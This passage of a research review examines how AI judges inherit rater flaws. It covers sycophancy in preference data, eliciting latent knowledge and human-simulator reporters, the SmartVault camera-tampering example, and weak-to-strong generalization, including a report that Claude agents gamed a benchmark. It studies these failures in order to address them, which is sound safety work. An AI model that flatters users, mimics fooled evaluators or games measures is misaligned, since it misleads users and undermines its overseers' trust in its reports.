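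Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards reward. If all the agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all the correcting ones, then

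new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Suppose the model agreed with such claims 30% of the time before training. After training, it agrees 39% of the time with a β of 1, and 76% with a β of 5. Strong training can turn a modest preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model. A model that agreed with false beliefs only 1% of the time before training changes less, rising to about 7% with a β of 5.

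Real prompts have many possible answers, some that agree with the user and some that correct the user. When training is weak, its effect depends on the average reward gap between these two groups. That gap can favor correction even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs, for example when the agreeing answer wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs but only 5% in a tenth. Balancing the topics doesn't help, because if raters reward agreement with users on both sides of a political issue, the reward model learns to favor agreement on both sides.

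Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often reward models favor agreement in practice, using factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favored correction more often than not. When the highest-scoring of several new answers was picked, agreement rose with the number of answers on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on the rest. Whether training on these reward models makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

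### The 2023 evidence

Much of the case against human preferences goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 use 23 features to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They then estimated how each feature affected which answer the crowdworkers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

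Next, they tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these choices, with 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a sycophantic answer to a brief correction 95% of the time. Some of that preference may have been for detail, since the brief corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. The crowdworkers had no internet access, and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how people and reward models respond to unusually persuasive sycophancy.

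The effects on trained models were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly gave flattering feedback on work the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes, both forms of sycophancy. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the user's mistakes.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

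Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same tendency in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena records real users' votes, and in Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four answers. A language model rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from 0 to 6. It also flagged answers that agreed when they should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. The table shows how often the preferred and rejected answers differed on each measure.

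| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Rejected answer more agreeable (%) | Only preferred answer wrongly agreed (%) | Only rejected answer wrongly agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 24.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 19.8 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Preferred answers were more agreeable in all three datasets, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For wrong agreement, the margins were only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, so some of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

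However, the margins for wrong agreement are small mainly because both answers had the same flag in at least 80% of pairs. In the HH-RLHF pairs where only one answer wrongly agreed, raters chose that answer 58% of the time. Where one answer was simply more agreeable, they chose it 59% of the time, so their preference for agreement was hardly weaker when the agreement was wrong. The same two figures were 55% and 59% for Chatbot Arena, and 50% and 52% for Community Alignment. An answer can also win for unrelated reasons, such as being clearer, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of agreement. The flags are also noisy, since different grading models agreed on them at a kappa of only 0.39 to 0.52.

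*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines when in training models become sycophantic. The researchers tested three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The developers first trained a base model on large amounts of text, then fine-tuned it on example answers, trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and made some final changes. One test, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another, the Perez test, measures how often it picks the user's opinion from two options, so 50% is neutral. A third, ELEPHANT, covers social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

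| Test and model | Base (%) | After example answers (%) | After preference pairs (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
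| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on preference pairs raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The models were already highly sycophantic before this training. OLMo 3's score on the Perez test rose most in the last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can verify.

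Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data produced it. Preferred answers produced it more strongly than rejected ones in all three models. They nevertheless attributed more of the sycophancy to the example answers, which produced the pattern to a similar degree and made up 7 to 43 times as many training examples. But the pattern may not be a good measure of sycophancy, because the dataset that produced it most strongly in OLMo 3 consists of mathematics problems.

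The two studies are compatible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured which answers raters preferred but didn't train a model on those choices. Yang and colleagues measured how the models' behavior changed, and their own comparison of preferred and rejected answers is consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result. A dataset can favor agreement slightly without making a model noticeably more sycophantic, because it also rewards accuracy and because a model that already sides with the user 92% of the time has little room to get worse.

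The stage-by-stage results don't fully rule out human raters as a cause either. Some of the preference pairs don't seem to have come from people, since one group of OLMo 3's pairs is labelled "llm_judged". Other language models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences could have entered the answers this way. A better test would be to train the same model twice on human-labelled pairs, once as they are and once reweighted so that agreeing and correcting answers win equally often when the user is wrong.

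The training stage that made chatbots sycophantic matters less to someone building a judge. An accurate predictor of the HH-RLHF raters' choices will learn that they tend to prefer the more agreeable answer, whether or not those choices caused sycophancy in any released model.

### Verdicts that record no preference

A label can also be flawed because the rater had no preference to record. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common in the data used for RLHF, especially on questions of value. The paper borrows the term "non-attitude" from survey research. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

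Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people may choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality." Constructed preferences still contain some information about what a person values, but they may change when the question is reworded.

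One rating can't reveal whether a preference lies behind it. The proposed test asks the same person again after changing something that shouldn't matter:

consistency = share of repeated items on which the two ratings differ by at most 15 points out of 100

| What changes | What inconsistent ratings suggest |
|---|---|
| The time | The rater has no preference |
| The wording, but not the meaning | The rater formed the preference on the spot |
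| The order of the answers | The rater took a shortcut, such as settling for the first acceptable answer |
| The item, but not the value at stake | The rater has no settled position on that value |

PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, contains 683 cases in which the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of completely identical exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

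That classification depends on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the exchange. They attributed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk to non-attitudes, but carelessness could produce the same ratings. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

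Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, though removing raters from a small panel changes some majorities by chance. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. The stricter raters were not necessarily right, because someone who gives nearly everything 95 will look consistent whatever they think.

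Non-attitudes, verdicts given without a real preference, make agreement scores hard to interpret. Suppose raters have a real preference on 80 of 100 pairs and choose the first answer on the other 20. A judge that predicts all the real preferences and guesses on the rest will agree with the raters on about 90 pairs. A judge that also learns to pick the first answer when the two are about equally good could agree on all 100, but its higher score would come from learning a habit unrelated to the quality of either answer. If the raters had chosen at random on those 20 pairs, no judge could reliably score much above 90, however good its judgment.

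A predictive judge isn't making a mistake in either case. It is meant to predict whatever the raters did, so its accuracy can't show whether their labels were worth predicting. Giving raters some items twice can reveal inconsistent labeling, but not consistent differences in how raters interpret the question. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would give the same answers the second time.

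Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are real, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. Both of their datasets use numerical ratings, so it's unclear how often choices between two answers would fail the same test.

### Predicting better raters

Defenders of prediction can reply that these are faults in particular labels and that designers can collect better ones. The choice of raters and instructions seems to matter. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but slightly less agreeable in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

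Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest having one person write each prompt and another rate the answers. If raters like answers that match their own beliefs, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce the most sycophantic rewards. The paper offers this as a conjecture and doesn't test it.

Raters can also be given more time and better information. The crowdworkers who struggled with hard misconceptions couldn't look anything up, and letting them would be an easy improvement. In *TASTE*, discussion increased agreement among the researchers, at least on verdicts they were strongly confident about. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, so letting raters say they have no preference should remove some non-attitudes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for bias caused by changes in the rater's state.

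Another option is to leave the labels alone and correct the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a penalty for agreeing with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

In the Great Wall example, setting λ to 0.41 cancels the raters' preference. The penalty guarantees only that training won't make the model more sycophantic, so a model that agreed 30% of the time before training will still do so afterward. The penalty also requires someone to identify which beliefs are false. If a language model does this, the designer is relying on that model's own judgment.

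Sharma and colleagues had some success with a simpler correction. They placed a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, and it then selected less sycophantic answers. The reward model evidently had some information about the truth that it used too little by default. (This could still count as prediction, since raters might also choose differently if the user had asked for the truth.)

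### Where the judge's own standards come from

A judge that gives its own verdict doesn't have to repeat a flaw it recognizes in human verdicts. For example, it can mark down an answer that merely flatters the user, even if most raters would choose that answer. A judge that accurately predicts the raters' choice would have to favor it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia argue that their analysis supports using written rules or AI feedback to avoid inheriting raters' biases.

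But a model's own standards may be no better than people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of AI judges on pairs in which one answer had an added flaw, such as flattery or vagueness. The AI judges favored the flawed answers more than people did, particularly the sycophantic and vague ones. Judges like these would favor sycophantic answers less if they accurately predicted people's choices.

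Written criteria can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model using an AI judge that followed these rubrics. On average, the models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favored the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked these 20 qualities because the qualities seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

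That training used no human verdicts as labels, but human preferences may still have influenced the judge. Developers commonly train models on human choices and on answers from other models trained that way, so what a model treats as a supportive answer may already reflect what earlier raters rewarded. Asking the judge for its own verdict stops it from deliberately imitating raters but can't remove what it has learned from them.

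As with length bias, predicting the raters' verdicts reduces sycophancy only if the judge's own verdicts favor agreement with the user more than the raters' do. To check this, a designer can take conversations in which the user is known to be wrong and compare how often the raters, and the judge when giving its own verdict, choose the answer that agrees with the user.

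## When the judge knows more than the human

A rater can have sensible preferences and still give the wrong verdict for lack of information. Suppose a person and an AI judge both review a change to a bank's software. The person finds nothing wrong and approves it, but the model has found a hidden fault that would let strangers read customers' accounts. If asked to predict the person's verdict, the model should answer "approve", even though the bank would rather hear about the fault. Asking for the model's own verdict could reveal the fault, but if developers trained the model on human verdicts, it may have learned to give the verdict a human would reach even when asked for its own.

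### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. This information is called latent knowledge because the model uses it but the camera doesn't show it.

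Developers could add a reporter, a second component that reads the model's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator puts the model's calculations into human terms, so it answers "no" if they include a theft. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, so it answers "yes" if the diamond still appears to be there. The two disagree only when people are fooled.

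A judge asked to predict the human verdict is supposed to simulate a human. It is dangerous when a judge asked for its own assessment does the same, because nobody would know to discount its verdicts. If those verdicts are used as training rewards, a model that hides its faults well will score as highly as one that has none.

### A thousand labels, fifty of them wrong

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 software changes as safe or unsafe and gets 50 of them wrong. An honest reporter that always knows the truth matches 950 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Training fits a model to the labels, so it favors the simulator. If each assigns 99% probability to its chosen answer, the total loss, calculated as for a reward model, is about 10 for the simulator and 240 for the honest reporter.

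The simulator has this advantage only if the rater's mistakes are predictable. If the 50 mistakes were random, no reporter could foresee them, and the simulator would do no better than the honest reporter. Real mistakes are probably partly predictable. Suppose 60 of the changes have a fault in a file the rater rarely opens, and the rater missed 50 of these faults and caught 10. A simulator that calls all 60 changes safe matches the rater's label on 50 of them and on 990 changes overall, which is still more than the honest reporter's 950.

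If developers delete the 50 wrong labels, both reporters match all 950 that remain. The training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, then determines which reporter they get. Christiano and colleagues consider this tie a more fundamental obstacle than the wrong labels. If training favored the honest reporter when all the labels were correct, it would still do so with a few wrong ones. Developers could limit the number of wrong labels by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it's wrong, having another model point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that influence training most.

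Breaking the tie is harder. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. This should put a human simulator at a disadvantage, because it mostly ignores that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then vary as much as required without becoming any more honest.

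### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

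In one example, an AI weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. In the example's diagram, arrows run from the sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the answer. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the developers didn't observe the sunshine either and can't base their feedback on it.

An honest answer, under their definition, is the one the agent itself considers most probable. If Y is the fact in question, the answer y is honest when

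P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible answer y′, using the agent's own probabilities. An agent that gives sunshine 60%, rain 30% and fog 10% is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if it actually rained. This makes honesty possible for an agent that lacks information, though the definition covers only the answer and not how sure the agent is. A judge that is 51% confident in a verdict and one that is 99% confident would both be honest in giving it.

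The paper's two main theorems about training concern an "evaluation simulator", a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human. The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The rater who missed 50 of 60 faults in one file made learnable mistakes, but random slips on 5% of items wouldn't count. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects only the reward.

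The second is the impossibility theorem, which makes four assumptions:

1. The reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
3. The evaluator would make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

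Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that wants only to match the evaluator. The evaluator is always right during training, so this agent gives the same answers and earns the same reward as one that wants to state the truth. By the fourth assumption, training could produce the agent that matches the evaluator. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, that agent gives the wrong answer.

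The theorem depends most on its fourth assumption, so it doesn't apply to a training method that favors honest agents over simulators when both earn the same reward. Nor does it show that training will produce a simulator, or even that it probably will. Feedback based on a model's internal workings might favor honest agents in this way, and Friedl and colleagues suggest it as future work. Ordinary training could also have an inductive bias towards honesty, and if developers had good evidence of that bias, the fourth assumption would fail. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly than this, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior.

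The paper also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues worry that a model might instead predict the video perfectly using its own concepts, none of which corresponds to "diamond". It would then be unclear what an honest translation is.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

Whether training actually favors imitation is a question for experiments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. Their measure of success was

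performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A perfect imitator of the supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On the task closest to judging, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels on this task were human choices, so a student could have closed the whole gap and still shared every mistake the raters made.

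The students copied some of the supervisor's errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have copied errors on at least 10% of items. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the errors.

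Two other results were more encouraging. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also reduced the copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when the labels disagree. On the language tasks with the largest difference in size between supervisor and student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

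Training on flawed labels made the correct answer easier to find inside the model. The researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate on a model already trained on the flawed labels. A model trained fully on correct labels reached 82%.

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate how much of a problem imitation will be with people. A model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people think, but little predicting a smaller model's mistakes, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to copy.

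Later experiments also found copying. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), the strong model learned to reproduce the weak model's mistakes, so the weak model's accuracy limited the strong model's. Human raters tend to share biases, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes theoretically how much a systematic bias in the supervisor and the data affects the strong model. Another approach is to use the weak labels more selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) focuses on detecting whether the strong model already knows the answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) focuses on which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and notes that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when new items differ from those seen in training.

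The highest recovery came in 2026, when AI systems did the research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models on chat data. Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. But Anthropic found that the agents gamed the measure in ways it hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production. A score of 97% on one benchmark doesn't mean that developers can rely on flawed labels.

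### Alice and Bob

In the weak-to-strong experiments, it's not always clear whether a model gives a wrong answer because it is imitating its supervisor or because it doesn't know the right one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by training models to answer the same question correctly in one context and incorrectly in another. Training each of eight open models separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers produced 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice and a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition set, for example, a model given a Bob prompt should accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, so for 25 + 31 it should accept 66 and reject 56.

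The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity in Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. A probe that tracked the model's upcoming output would reproduce Bob's mistakes, while one that tracked the truth would give the correct answers instead. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts.

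Mallen and colleagues also ran a harder test, closer to the case of a judge that knows more than its raters. They trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions, which stood for items people can check, and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the difference, with an average AUROC of just under 0.8. That is far better than guessing but too low to rely on for a single verdict. The researchers also trained a detector on normal activity in easy Alice prompts, without showing it any wrong answers. It distinguished hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, so a designer might be able to tell that a judge has stopped tracking the truth even without being able to recover the right verdict.

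The same training also rewarded these models for correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, which encouraged them to keep the truth available. A judge trained only on one group's flawed verdicts gets no such encouragement, and its internal activity might be harder to read. Researchers have since developed other ways to read a model's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues cite activation oracles, a 2025 method that trains a language model to explain a model's internal activity, but they caution that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret.

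### Predicting a human with more time

A third target, between the rater's actual verdict and the model's own, is the verdict the rater would give with more time, information or care. *TASTE* used a modest version of this target by asking models to predict the verdicts researchers reached after discussion instead of their first impressions. Paul Christiano had earlier proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action that a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length.

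A judge that predicts what a rater would decide on reflection avoids the mistakes the rater would then correct, but not those the rater would still make after hours of thought. Similarly, an approval-directed chess player would reject a brilliant move if its overseer couldn't see the point of it, so its play is limited by the weaker of the player and the overseer.

The overseer's rating scale matters too. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a short detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it wastes only a few minutes, the agent takes the detour. A judge that predicts a yes-or-no verdict has the same problem, because the verdict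 doesn't record how bad a mistake would be.

More thinking time isn't always better. A person who reflected for years might come to care about different things, and nobody could check a forecast of what they would conclude. Christiano thought a few hours at a desk was close enough to ordinary life to avoid most of these problems.

### Giving the human more information

Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined how much a better-informed human could help with the SmartVault. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes all is well. The operator's labels would penalize a reporter that simulates this observer.

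A reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Developers could respond by having AI assistants teach the operator more science. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if the assistants were honest, ordinary training might discover useful patterns with less computation than it takes to explain them to people. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed human the developers have the resources to teach, and fail on everything beyond that person's understanding.

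These are worst-case arguments, and each step still helps. A judge that simulates a person who checks for 100 known weaknesses will catch many more faults than one that simulates a hurried observer. A designer might find that good enough for most practical work.

### Training with a description of the evaluator

A designer who has only poor feedback could tell the model how poor that feedback is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training examples and rely on the model to infer what that evaluator would want.

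In their first experiment, on political writing, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses written from four slanted viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its viewpoint. They then gave the model the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade pairs of responses to opposite sides of the same topic. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The shuffled result shows that the extra text alone didn't help.

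But before any of this training, the model scored 82.0% with the same "unbiased" instruction, though it refused more often. The biased data lowered its score by 32.2 points, and the labels restored 15.0 of them, or about 47%. A developer who could leave out the biased data would do better. Harris and colleagues point out that another Claude model wrote the training responses, so the grader may have favored a familiar style.

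The second experiment is closer to judging. Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number s, which measured how much the imaginary evaluator liked agreement:

| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | s |
| Right | Correct | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
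| Right | Incorrect | 0 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At 1.5, approving a wrong answer earned more reward than rejecting it, while at 0.5 approving earned half as much as rejecting. If the values were spread evenly, a model without labels would earn an average of 1 whether it approved or rejected a wrong answer, so it had no reason to correct the user. A model with labels could learn when correcting the user earned more reward. Harris and colleagues then tested it with the label for a completely strict evaluator (s = 0).

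Averaged over nine runs, the model wrongly approved the user's answer 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8%. But in three of the nine runs the method failed, and the model remained about as sycophantic as it was before training (47.4%), so the other six must have averaged roughly 10%.

The arithmetic task was also easier than it may appear, because the reward in training already favored correcting the user whenever s was below 1, and under the strict label the model only had to go further in that direction. The political experiment had no unbiased examples, and the recovery was partial. People can easily check one-digit sums and can at least compare two political articles, so neither experiment tests whether describing a better evaluator brings out knowledge that humans lack.

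### Is the ideal evaluator just the model itself?

On a factual question, a fully informed evaluator who makes no mistakes would give the true answer. A model predicting this evaluator does best by giving the answer it considers most probable, which is how Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer. Asking for the evaluator's answer and asking for the model's own therefore have the same correct response, but the model might still respond differently. Asking what an ideal evaluator would say might make it less likely to try to please the user, or might make it imitate the way people write about experts. Harris and colleagues didn't compare the ideal-evaluator label with a plain request for the model's own judgment.

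When values are involved, the model's own verdict can differ from the one the rater would give if they knew what the model knows. Suppose program A is easier to read than program B but has a hidden security fault that only the model has noticed. If the rater knew about the fault, they would give A 1 point for readability and −4 for the fault, and so prefer B. The model would give A 3 and −2, and so prefer A.

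| Whose verdict | Readability | Fault | Total for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater, unaware of the fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| The model | 3 | −2 | 1 | A |
| The rater, informed of the fault | 1 | −4 | −3 | B |

The rater and the model both choose A, but the rater would choose B after learning what the model knows. A judge that predicts this informed choice combines the model's knowledge with the rater's priorities. An "ideal evaluator" is a much less specific target, because the model has to supply the evaluator's priorities if the prompt doesn't say whose to use.

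A designer can check this kind of prediction by informing the rater. For each of 200 programs with a hidden fault, the judge could predict the rater's verdicts before and after the fault is explained. The designer would then collect both verdicts from the rater and compare them with the predictions. The explanations have to be accurate, since a persuasive account of a nonexistent fault might also change the rater's mind and make the prediction look right.

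A designer can test whether a judge simulates uninformed raters by planting faults. Suppose a programmer hides a fault in each of 100 programs and the raters miss 90 of them. A judge that simulates these raters will approve about 90 programs, while one that reports what it finds should reject far more than 10 if it can detect the faults. A similar method, called sandwiching, uses labels from people less capable than the model, then tests the result against the verdicts of more capable experts. Both methods need someone who knows the answer, so a judge could pass by simulating the programmer or the expert.

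If even the best available person can't recognize the right verdict after hearing an explanation, people can't tell from verdicts alone whether a judge is honest or simulating that person. Probes might help, but people have to label the examples used to train or test them, and a probe that works on those examples may fail on harder ones. Sometimes events reveal the right verdict, as when someone breaks into software that the judge had approved. A designer can use such cases to test the next judge if the harm was small enough to accept and someone traced it to the fault.
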